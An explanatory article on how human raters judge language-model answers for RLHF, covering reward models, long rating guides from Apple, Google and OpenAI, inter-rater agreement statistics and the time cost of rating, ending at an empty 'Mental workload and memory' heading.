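# Long rating guides for judging AI answers, and the burden they place on human raters

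## What raters do and how their agreement is measured

Human rating is the practice of paying people to judge the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Raters, also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers, read a prompt and one or more answers to it, then record how good the answers are. They follow a rating guide, which contains written instructions on what to judge, which scales to use and which rules to apply. Some guides are brief, while Apple's is 170 pages long. Each unit of work, called an item, consists of a prompt, any earlier conversation and the answers to be judged. Developers use the ratings to train models and to find out whether one model is better than another.

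### From the rater's screen to the model

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils in Denver and wants the reply in one sentence. Answer A is one sentence but wrongly gives 100 °C. Answer B correctly gives about 95 °C but adds a second sentence, explaining that the city is some 1,600 metres above sea level, where air pressure is lower. Many guides contain a priority rule for such conflicts between accuracy and form. If the rule puts accuracy first, the rater should pick B.

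Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what OpenAI did with choices of this kind when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, most of whose work was to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt or to write model answers themselves. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Only differences between the numbers matter:

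probability that raters prefer B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives B a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. OpenAI then let the language model write new answers, had the reward model score them, and trained the language model towards high scores. No rater reads most of those answers, so any mistake the reward model has picked up from the labels carries over to prompts no rater has seen. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that developers can shorten this process by training the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

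Preference datasets record little of the rater's reasoning. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a typical dataset holds the prompt, the answers and which answer the rater preferred, and the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one stable preference. A vote for answer B is recorded the same way whether the rater looked up a fact or just liked the longer answer.

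To measure a model's performance, raters compare its answers with another model's, and the developer counts how often each model wins. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, an older model of the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points). Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore be preferred during training but not in evaluation.

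### The forms a judgement takes

Raters can record their view of the Denver item in several ways.

| Form | What the rater might enter |
|---|---|
| Preference comparison | B is better than A |
| Numeric scale | Overall quality from 1 to 7: A gets 2, B gets 5 |
| Category label | States something false: A yes, B no. Breaks the user's instruction: A no, B yes |
| Written comment | "A gives the sea-level figure. B is right for Denver but uses two sentences." |

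A preference comparison can be used directly to train a reward model, but it doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were poor. Numeric scores can be compared across prompts, as long as raters mean the same thing by a 5. Labels show what was wrong with an answer, and comments can show why the rater thought so.

Many forms mix these types. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to place each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and to justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. In their evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall score from 1 to 7 for each answer, along with eleven yes-or-no labels for things such as made-up facts and violent content. An earlier question, whether an answer was "potentially harmful", had proved unworkable because raters had to guess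 how somebody would use the text. Even when raters grade the strength of a preference, developers often reduce it to a binary signal for the reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If raters score categories separately, developers also need a rule for combining those scores into a reward.

No single type of rating dominates in published research. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers in which people judged long machine-written texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales (a fixed row of graded options) in 22%, other numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and rankings in 3%. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines their raters used.

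### Rater burden

Survey researchers have long worried about a similar burden on the people who fill in their questionnaires. *Monitoring and reducing respondent burden*, guidance from Britain's Government Statistical Service, adopts a definition of burden as the degree to which people find a survey difficult, time-consuming or stressful. In *Response Burden*, Yan and Williams (2022) distinguish this perceived burden from objective burden, such as the number of pages or questions. They trace the idea to a 1977 paper by Bradburn, who named four sources of burden: the length of the interview, the effort it takes, how often people face one, and the stress it causes. In one study that Yan and Williams review, the time people spent on a set of tasks, an objective measure, was not closely related to how burdensome they found them.

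Rater burden means the time, reading, memory and attention that a guide objectively requires of a rater. Its parts grow for different reasons.

Raters first have to learn the guide. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), reviewers scored chatbot answers on a fixed scheme of behaviours. The human work took 218 hours. Calibration among experts and writing the manual took 40 of these, and onboarding and reliability workshops took 15, so about a quarter of the time was spent before the main round began. The main round of 4,924 judgements took the other 163 hours. Learning the guide also takes some continued effort, since raters have to remember the rules or look them up again for each item.

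Then the rater reads the item. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, the prompt and earlier conversation average 2,638 characters and each answer averages 1,695, so a prompt with two answers comes to about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand English words. Checking facts takes the least predictable amount of time. A rater can find the boiling point of water in Denver in a minute, but according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), checking a single claim in a research report written by an AI system can take hours, and one report may contain hundreds of claims.

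Raters have more judgements to make as the number of categories and answers grows. OpenAI's form has one score and eleven labels for each answer, so rating two answers takes 24 entries. Raters who must justify their choice also spend time writing, even if the guide asks for only a sentence or two. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, the work repeated for every item took about 12 minutes per comparison. Its 29 professional raters each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, using whatever tools they needed to check facts.

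### Agreement beyond chance

Most answers have no official rating to check a rater's label against, so developers usually give the same item to several raters and measure how often they agree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they described as "quite high" for such a complex task. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels were used to train them.

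A raw percentage of this kind can flatter the raters, because people who guess will also agree now and then. Suppose that two raters each flag 10% of answers as harmful, and that they agree on 88% of items. If each flagged answers at random at that rate, both would flag 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the answers and both would pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, gives the share of the remaining room that the raters filled:

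kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Out of 100 answers, both raters flagged four as harmful, both passed 84, and each flagged six that the other had passed. They agreed on 88% of all answers, but on only four of the 16 that at least one of them flagged. If each rater had flagged half of all answers, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76 instead of 0.33.

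Real data show the same gap. For *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers of Persian sorted model answers about idioms and proverbs into correct, incorrect and hallucinated. They agreed on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's answers and 94.0% of Qwen3-235B's, yet kappa was 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.58 for Qwen3. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 47% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Qwen3. OpenAI's raw figure of 72.6% can also make its raters seem more consistent than they were. If they chose each side of a pair about equally often, it corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45.

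Kappa can also seem too low. When nearly every rater gives nearly every answer the same label, the agreement expected by chance approaches 100%, and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. *MARCH* (2025) reports a low kappa on a question to which almost all raters had answered yes, and attributes it to this prevalence effect. The arithmetic seems right, but a sample with hardly any bad answers also gives little evidence that the raters would have recognised one.

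On an ordered scale, a 0 against a 4 is a worse disagreement than a 0 against a 1, so the measure of agreement should account for distance. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3, uses a weighted kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered scales, and it works with any number of raters and with incomplete data. It compares the observed disagreement, weighted by distance if the scale is ordered, with the disagreement expected by chance. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients of this type suit many language tasks better than unweighted kappa does, but are harder to interpret.

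Agreement scores depend on whether they are calculated before or after labels are checked and filtered. For HelpSteer2, weighted kappa on helpfulness was 0.465 for the initial labels and 0.706 after a round of quality checks with at least two human reviews per label. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3, but they had three to five raters per item, kept the three ratings closest to one another, and threw out items on which even those three were far apart. They cite this filtering as one reason for the high figure, which describes the labels that remained and is a much weaker guide to how often two raters would agree on a new item.

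Agreement also depends on what the raters have to agree on. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) had three raters mark errors in machine-written text. Alpha was 0.90 for the overall quality of the competing systems, 0.37 for which words were wrong, and close to zero for the error type "misleading". Averaging over many items cancels much of the random error, so a comparison of models can be stable even when individual labels are unreliable. Large differences between the systems would also help make the comparison stable.

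Some of the instability in ratings comes from individual raters changing their choices. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They made the same choice in 73.9% of the cases they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". Two raters are unlikely to agree reliably on pairs for which even a single rater's choice changes.

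### Why agreement is not correctness

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is its correctness against some standard. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with a mercury thermometer whose readings vary by 0.1 °C and an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and it would still be more reliable if its scale were printed five degrees too high, although every reading would then be wrong.

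Raters can all make the same mistake. Suppose five raters remember from school that water boils at 100 °C and see no need to check, so they all choose answer A. Their agreement is perfect, but the reward model learns from five votes for a false answer. Adding more raters with the same belief would not help, because averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares.

A rating guide can itself lead raters to agree on the wrong verdict. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. A guide that asked only about accuracy would settle the dispute in favour of the first reviewer, which would raise agreement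 without making the answer more useful. Mei and colleagues point out that low agreement can reflect either unclear instructions or genuine differences of opinion. Of the papers they examined that used more than one rater, only 51% reported agreement.

The problem grows when the same people supply both the training labels and the test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with this kind of training, calls such an evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the model fits its raters. In that study, the researchers and the hired raters each picked the best of four texts. Their choices matched 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where guessing would give 25%. OpenAI later repeated the InstructGPT comparisons with separate raters who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as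 the original raters. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the original raters' quirks. But the new raters came from the same vendors, and the comparison would not have revealed a misconception that both groups shared.

Directly testing whether raters are correct requires items whose answers are already known. Huang and colleagues hid such claims among the sentences of AI-written research reports and gave them to PhD-level specialists working in their own fields. The researchers had introduced an error into four out of five of the hidden claims. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but their accuracy was 60.8%. These claims are much harder to verify than most of what a chatbot says, so the figure does not apply to everyday rating, but expertise and a financial incentive were evidently not enough to make the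 labels correct.

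## How a long rating guide is built

Apple's 170-page guide is a confidential document called *Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor*, dated 27 January 2025. Most public knowledge of it comes from *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*, an article in the trade publication Search Engine Land, which received a copy from an anonymous source. Apple had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared. The word "Vendor" suggests that Apple wrote this edition for outside firms that employ its raters.

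Three other guides help to show which of its features are common. OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave InstructGPT's raters in 2022. Google's 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025) explain how to rate search results. In *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, Rijo (2026) reports that Google had about 16,000 of these raters in 2023 and traces leaked copies of the guide back to 2008. The newest guide belongs to Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe it in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media.

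### Purpose and request

Apple tells its raters to make sure that answers are "relevant, accurate, concise, and safe", and says it needs people for this because the assistant has trouble judging its own accuracy and safety. A statement of purpose gives raters something to reason from in cases the rules don't cover. Google also uses its opening pages to prevent two misunderstandings. It tells raters that no single rating moves a page up or down in the search results, and that they should follow the guide and the standards of their region, not their own preferences, religious beliefs or political views.

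Apple divides the work into three stages. Raters assess the user's request, rate each answer separately and then compare the answers.

Raters decide whether a request is clear, appropriate or potentially harmful before they judge any answer, because the quality of an answer depends on the request. A refusal, for example, is the right reply to a request for help with fraud but not to a request for a recipe. Raters also have to work out what the user wants. Some instructions are explicit, such as "List three tips in bullet points". Others are implied. A user who asked for an article for a five-year-old and then writes "Another article please" presumably wants the same reading level. Apple expects raters to open links and reread the conversation to find these instructions.

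On Project Lily, raters write a summary of what they think the user wants before they score anything. This takes longer than ticking a box, but it would let a reviewer see whether a low score came from a bad answer or a misread request. Raters sometimes see an overview of the user's past ChatGPT requests, which may help them guess the intent but gives them more to read. InstructGPT's raters had to infer the intent from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may sometimes have got it wrong.

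### Categories, scale points and examples

Apple's six categories are following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and satisfaction. Separate categories can show what is wrong with an answer, but only if raters understand each category the same way. Much of the guide therefore consists of definitions.

Some terms in Apple's guide depart from everyday usage. A truthful answer must be correct about the world, but if the user supplies a text to work from, the answer must also rely on that text alone. A summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere is "not truthful", although most people would call it accurate. Language covers spelling, units, currency and idiom as well as grammar, so "color" is a fault in an answer for a British user. Apple also warns against tailoring answers too heavily to the user's country, so a Canadian who asks for a reading list should not get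 only Canadian authors. Under concision, raters look for digressions, jargon and repetition, but a long answer can still earn the top rating if everything in it is relevant.

For harmfulness, Apple lists eight kinds of content:

- intolerance, such as hate speech
- indecent content
- extreme harm, such as encouraging suicide
- psychological danger, such as emotional manipulation
- misconduct, such as fraud or plagiarism
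- disinformation with effects in the real world
- privacy and data risks
- the Apple brand

According to Search Engine Land, the last entry covers anything related to Apple's advertising, news, people and products. A harmless answer about an iPhone could fall under it. If Apple trained a model on the harmfulness rating alone, the training data would not distinguish risks to users from risks to the company's image.

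Satisfaction is an overall judgement that draws on the other five categories. Apple also asks raters to consider eight other things, including relevance, formatting and whether the assistant should have asked a clarifying question.

Raters also need to know where one point on a scale ends and the next begins. An answer is Partially Truthful if its main claim is right but a supporting detail is wrong. If a user asks for 200 words, an answer within about 5% of that length is still Fully Following, and an answer of 500 words is Not Following. These examples don't cover a 240-word answer, so the rater must decide how to score it. OpenAI left similar gaps in a separate task, in which raters used a seven-point scale to judge how well a piece of text continued its opening. It described only points 1, 4 and 7, and told raters to use the 7 "pretty liberally".

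Worked examples help to fill such gaps, and Google relies on them heavily. Its raters use two main scales: Page Quality, for how well a page achieves its purpose, and Needs Met, for how well a result serves the person searching. Going by the table of contents, a little over 50 of the guide's 182 pages consist of examples for particular ratings on these scales. Elsewhere, Google uses one encyclopedia article about cash machines twice. The article is very helpful to someone who searches for "history of ATM machines", but it fails someone who types "atm near me" and needs cash. The pair shows raters how much a rating can change with the search, which would be hard to convey with a written rule alone.

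### Fourteen judgements on one item

Consider again the request for the boiling point of water in Denver, in one sentence. Answer A is short but wrong, while answer B is right but adds a second sentence. The rater finds the request clear and harmless. Apple's definitions then lead to ratings roughly like these:

| Category | Scale | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fully, Partially, Not Following | Fully Following | Partially Following |
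| Language | Faults to flag | None for a British user | None for a British user |
| Concision | Good, Acceptable, Bad | Good | Acceptable |
| Truthfulness | Truthful, Partially Truthful, Not Truthful | Not Truthful | Truthful |
| Harmfulness | Not, Maybe, Clearly Harmful | Not Harmful | Not Harmful |
| Satisfaction | Highly or Slightly Satisfying, Slightly or Highly Unsatisfying | Highly Unsatisfying | Slightly Satisfying |

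Another rater could reasonably fill in parts of this table differently. They might treat answer B's two sentences instead of one as a lapse in format and rate it Partially Following, or as a broken limit and rate it Not Following. Celsius suits a British user but not an American one, so the rater has to check the user's region. A wrong boiling point might even count as disinformation if somebody relied on it to sterilise jars. Answer B's extra sentence also lowers three of its ratings, those for following instructions, concision and satisfaction.

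The rater now compares the two answers and can call one of them Much Better, Better or Slightly Better, or rate them the Same. Answer B is Much Better if it clearly fulfils the request and answer A does not. If the rater thinks the broken length limit matters, answer B may be only Better.

This simple item has taken one judgement on the request, six ratings for each answer and one comparison, or 14 judgements. The true number may be higher, since the form may ask separately whether the request is clear, appropriate and harmful. It also rises quickly with more answers. For n answers, if raters compare every pair:

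judgements = 1 + 6n + n(n − 1)/2

Three answers take 22 judgements and four take 31.

The length of a guide is a poor indication of how many ratings raters must give. Google's guide runs to 182 pages, but its raters mainly use two scales per search result. The published extract of OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions is about a page long, but raters made 25 entries for two answers, including the ranking, and 22 of those were for yes-or-no questions. Raters on Project Lily score each answer from 1 to 7 and write a critique of it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Counting their summary of the user's request, two answers would take only five entries, but three of those are pieces of writing.

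### Ratings the form rejects

Apple's rating software enforces some of the rules. To prevent contradictory ratings, it blocks the top satisfaction score, Highly Satisfying, and shows an error message if the rater has marked the answer as not fully truthful, badly written, too wordy, even slightly harmful or failing to follow instructions.

Following instructions, concision, truthfulness and harmfulness are each rated on a three-point scale, which makes 81 possible combinations. Only one of them can receive the top score if the rule is read strictly. Four can if the rule also accepts answers that are Partially Following or Acceptable in length. Answer B in the Denver example would probably miss the top score because of one helpful sentence.

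Blocking an entry keeps a rater's ratings consistent with one another but doesn't ensure they are correct. A rater who overlooks the false temperature in answer A can still call it Highly Satisfying. A rater who thinks answer B deserves the top score can go back and change Partially Following to Fully Following, and the software will accept the change. Truthful answers will also tend to get higher satisfaction scores than untruthful ones partly because the form requires it, so the pattern gives Apple only weak evidence that raters found the truthful answers more satisfying.

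Google uses its form to save raters work. In some tasks, the form greys out the scales for results that raters don't need to judge and shows those results only as context. It also marks some duplicates automatically, and raters cannot undo these marks.

### When categories conflict

Apple's priority rule is that raters should always rank truthful and safe answers above misleading or harmful ones, even when those are more eloquent or better formatted. A harmful answer also fails, however accurate or useful it is. Google has a similar rule for web pages. Rijo explains that a page with a deceptive or harmful purpose gets the lowest grade before the rater weighs anything else.

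Search Engine Land reports that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better in context, which seems to contradict Apple's priority rule. This is the reporter's summary of the comparison stage, not a quotation, whereas the article attributes the priority rule directly to the guidelines.

A rule that puts truthfulness first can be compatible with a preference for kinder answers. Suppose a user whose cat has died of kidney disease asks whether they should have noticed sooner. One answer correctly lists the early signs. Another is sympathetic and correctly says that the early signs are easy to miss. Both are truthful, so the rule leaves the rater free to prefer the kinder answer. If the kinder answer claimed that the disease has no early signs, the rater would have to prefer the list.

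A kind answer that gets a small detail wrong is the difficult case. It would be Partially Truthful, and the rater would have to decide whether the error makes it "misleading". If not, the rater could rank it first, even though the form allows the top satisfaction score for the list but not for the kind answer.

OpenAI's final instructions for InstructGPT explicitly cover this case. Raters should usually favour the more truthful and harmless answer, but should choose the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. This is more flexible than Apple's rule, but raters have to judge how much more helpful one answer is, how much less truthful it is, and how high the stakes are. They might well disagree on whether answering a question about a dead cat counts as giving medical advice.

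If the answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, OpenAI has raters rank the one more likely to harm the end user lower, or call a tie if they can't tell. When the rules don't settle a comparison, both OpenAI and Apple rely on the rater's own preference. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggests asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Apple has its raters imagine they are the user and ask nearly the same question.

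Short guides need priority rules too. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, published its *Guidelines* on a single web page. They put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" without ranking one above the other, but settle one specific conflict by placing an answer that admits to not knowing below a correct answer and above an incorrect one.

Developers do not always know the right order of priority either. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT but used a different order in the final evaluations. Training with the evaluation order would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They expected this to be difficult because acceptable risk varies between applications and the model might also start refusing innocent requests, so they left the problem for later work. Raters could not have worked out the training order from the definitions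 of the categories, because it depended on what OpenAI wanted the model to do.

Even with priority rules, raters disagree. OpenAI's original raters for InstructGPT, who had taken a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Candidates taking the test were expected to agree with the researchers on roughly 75% of comparisons, among other things. A separate group, hired to check the results, had not taken the test and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). These figures show no sign that screening made raters agree more, but they don't come from an experiment designed to test that. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (±4 points), so part of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

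Unclear instructions do not seem to be the main cause of disagreement between raters. In a survey of InstructGPT's raters, all 19 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what to do, though the survey was voluntary and satisfied raters may have been more likely to reply. Two people can find the same rule clear and still apply it differently, particularly if it depends on words such as "slightly" and "much".

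### What raters leave to others

Raters also need a way to decline items they cannot judge. Google gives them a button for releasing a task and a menu of reasons, including technical problems and lack of expertise. Its examples of searches that may require specialist knowledge include the hormone cortisol and add-ons for the game Minecraft. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to skip very unclear tasks and answered their questions in a shared chat room. LAION tells raters not to rate an answer if they are unsure whether it is accurate. Project Lily's raters must escalate conversations that contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

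These rules keep guesses out of the data, but they can also skew it. If raters skip whatever they cannot check, a reward model will learn mostly from questions that were easy to check. Raters in a hurry may also be tempted to skip tasks. Google may therefore ask raters for more details about the tasks they skip, depending on the number and type.

OpenAI has reportedly taken most fact-checking away from Project Lily's raters. One of their guides describes an excellent answer as accurate as well as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", but raters do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. They look for faults such as flattery, emojis, stock AI phrasing and claims to human experience. For example, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...".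 Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates factual accuracy. This division could save raters a lot of time, but they might give a high score to a false answer written in a pleasant style, so OpenAI would have to combine their ratings with another team's.

### Why guides grow

A rating guide tends to grow as raters run into ambiguities like those in the Denver example. If two raters disagree about whether an extra sentence makes an answer Partially Following or Not Following, someone in charge decides, and the decision goes into the guide as a rule or an example so that the next rater does not have to ask.

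Google explains on its company blog that it sometimes identifies concepts that raters find especially challenging and then changes the guide to improve their ratings. Its example is advice from 2020 on when a dictionary or encyclopedia result is useful. Google's *General Guidelines* (2019) had no section on this subject, but the 2025 edition has one that spans three pages and covers five example searches. According to that section, a dictionary entry is helpful for "obsequious", but even a detailed encyclopedia article is not very helpful for "cafeteria", because most people who search for that word are looking for somewhere to eat.

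Ouyang and colleagues also amended OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT when they were confusing or inconsistent, and as they better understood what they wanted to measure. OpenAI replaced its unworkable question about "potentially harmful" answers with several narrower ones, which reduced guesswork for raters but gave them more questions to answer.

Other additions come from changes in policies or products rather than disputes between raters. Google added eleven pages in January 2025, when it aligned the guide with its web spam policies and defined three types of abuse, including the reuse of expired domains. Later that year, it added examples to help raters judge AI Overviews, the newer machine-written summaries in its search results.

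Google also removes text from its guide. Most of the edition lengths below come from Rijo. The 2019 and 2020 lengths come from Search Engine Roundtable (2020), and the November 2023 length comes from Search Engine Roundtable (2024).

| Edition of Google's guide | Pages |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 161 |
| November 2015 | 160 |
| December 2019 | 168 |
| October 2020 | 175 |
| July 2022 | 167 |
| November 2023 | 168 |
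| March 2024 | 170 |
| January 2025 | 181 |
| September 2025 | 182 |

The guide grew by only 21 pages in twelve years, and more than half of that came in January 2025. In November 2023, Google (2023) simplified the definitions on its Needs Met scale and cut outdated and redundant examples. The guide would presumably be much longer if Google had added a rule for every dispute and never removed one.

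The contents pages of Google's guide show that, between 2019 and 2025, the section on the lowest-quality web pages grew from 16 pages to 30, and the whole part on Page Quality grew from 58 to 85. The part on Needs Met shrank from 76 pages to 62. Google also dropped its sections on phone commands and on a flag for upsetting or offensive results. Examples attached to particular scale points took up slightly less space by 2025. Disputed cases may well lead to new examples, as the advice on dictionaries suggests, but Google also removes old ones.

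Raters have to relearn more than the change in page count suggests. The October 2020 edition was only seven pages longer than its predecessor, but Search Engine Roundtable compared the two with software and found 281 replacements and 233 insertions. A change log helps raters find what is new. It can also help developers tell which rules applied when a rater produced a given label, since ratings made under different versions may not be comparable. Google's log lists four revisions between September 2023 and September 2025, and all four added examples.

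Apple revised its guide more often. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to 23 September 2024, version 3.2 to 11 November and version 3.3 to 27 January 2025, and reports no huge changes between them. Raters had to check three editions for new rules in about four months, but these dates don't show whether the guide was getting longer.

Each revision can also leave an old rule in conflict with a new one. A Project Lily contractor told 404 Media that the guidelines keep changing and contradict one another, "at times" according to IBTimes Australia's retelling and "often" according to Tom's Hardware's. This is one person's complaint, and neither retelling gives an example. OpenAI's published instructions for rating toxic text contain a contradiction. Raters must score from 0 to 2 how plausibly a text continues its opening, but the instructions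 then describe scores of 1, 4 and 7. Further down, a plausible text gets a 2, which would be near the bottom of the seven-point scale. OpenAI may have replaced the shorter scale with the longer one and missed two places where the old one appeared.

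## How much work one rating takes

Raters have to go back to the rating guide each time a new edition comes out. How much this slows them down depends on how many items they rate before the next edition and on how long the rest of the job takes.

### Adding up the time for one item

The time a rater spends on one item has four parts:

time per item = L / n + R + F + J

L is the time it takes to learn the guide, and n is the number of items the rater finishes before the guide changes. R is the time spent reading the prompt and the answers, and F is the time spent checking facts. J is the time spent making the separate judgements, including looking up any rules the rater has forgotten.

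Suppose Apple's 170-page guide has 300 words per page and a rater reads 240 words a minute. Reading all 51,000 words once would then take about 3.5 hours. Suppose also that the prompt and two answers total 1,000 words, that checking a fact takes one minute, and that each of the 14 judgements on Apple's form takes ten seconds.

| Part of the work | Minutes per item if the guide lasts 200 items | Minutes per item if it lasts 20 items |
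|---|---|---|
| Learning the guide | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Reading the item | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Checking facts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Making 14 judgements | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total | 8.6 | 18.1 |

Learning takes about an eighth of the time in the first case and well over half in the second, assuming raters have to read the whole replacement guide.

Full-time raters on a stable project would have a lighter burden than either column indicates. Apple's last three known editions appeared seven and eleven weeks apart. A rater who spent 15 minutes on each item, eight hours a day, would finish 1,120 items in seven working weeks, and rereading the entire guide would add only 11 seconds to each. The burden is heavier for people who rate occasionally or move between projects. For the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed a rater who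 had worked on five projects in about a year and a half.

Few people could remember all the exceptions after reading 51,000 words of rules once. If a rater looks up two rules per item and each search takes 30 seconds, that adds a minute to every item, and the added time shrinks only as the rater learns the rules. An experienced rater could therefore have spent far more time looking up rules than reading the guide the first time.

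Preparation also includes writing the manual, calibration and training. In the project behind *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, these added about 40 seconds to each judgement in the main round, which itself took about two minutes.

### What timing studies recorded

Estimating the work in one rating requires few assumptions when researchers have timed the raters. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had nine full-time raters in Hyderabad judge machine-written text by answering two yes-or-no questions. Raters first said whether they could understand the text without seeing its source. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it supported everything in the text. The texts were answers in a conversation, summaries of news articles and descriptions of tables.

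| Stage | Conversational answers | News summaries | Table descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with written justifications | 375 seconds | 687 seconds | 325 seconds |
| Start of the main work | 137 seconds | 308 seconds | 238 seconds |
| End of the main work | 73 seconds | 264 seconds | 194 seconds |

Rashkin and colleagues attribute the drop in rating time after the pilot mainly to raters no longer having to type out their reasons. For conversational answers and summaries, the time fell by more than half. Some of the drop came from practice, but it still suggests that writing a short justification can take longer than making the judgement it explains.

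Rashkin and colleagues attribute the later drop in rating time to practice. The time fell by almost half for conversational answers but by only 14% for summaries. Practice probably helps raters apply the rules faster but does little to speed up their reading of a news article. The raters also got much more practice on conversational answers. They had worked on related tasks before the study, and the last stage covered 4,022 conversational tasks but only 900 summaries. Rashkin and colleagues note that the time for summaries might have fallen further with more work.

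Some evidence suggests that quality didn't suffer as raters sped up. A project lead checked samples of the summary ratings and put their quality at 67% in the first batch and 100% from the fourth batch on. But the first sample held only about five ratings, and the project lead was on the same team as the raters. Two of the researchers also rated 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries. Agreement on whether the source supported a conversational answer (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.76 among the raters but 0.54 between the raters and the researchers. Most disagreements involved ambiguous cases, in which the raters tended to be more lenient. Practice may have made the raters quick and consistent without bringing them up to the researchers' standard.

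These raters had an easier job than many people who judge chatbots. They answered two questions about one text and had the source, so they didn't need to search for evidence. But five people rated each item, so a summary still took about 22 minutes of rating time in total at the end of the study.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports how long raters took when they had no facts to check. Seven students read 60 pairs of short stories of about 500 words each. For each pair, they chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then overall. The definitions of the qualities fit at the top of the page. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest student and 418 seconds for the slowest.

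At 240 words a minute, reading two such stories would take more than four minutes. The fastest student either read at more than twice that speed or did not read everything. The study attributes the speed to the student's experience as an English major and professional reader. It also reports that leaving this student out changed the overall results by no more than 1.9 percentage points. This check is weak because agreement among the students was close to chance, with an average alpha of 0.07. Removing one of the seven might not have changed the results much even if that student had been guessing.

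The same study looked for fatigue. The students kept a steady pace, and four of the seven reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought tiredness would have changed their ratings and two said "maybe". A steady pace doesn't rule out fatigue, because a tired rater can keep the same speed by reading less carefully. The students also had a week to rate 60 pairs, so their experience is weak evidence about people who rate dozens of items a day.

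Fact-checking can make a rating take far longer than any of these figures, and *DeepFact* reports hours for a single claim. To predict the cost of a rating project, a developer therefore needs to know how much checking the answers require, as well as how long the form is.

### Mental workload and memory

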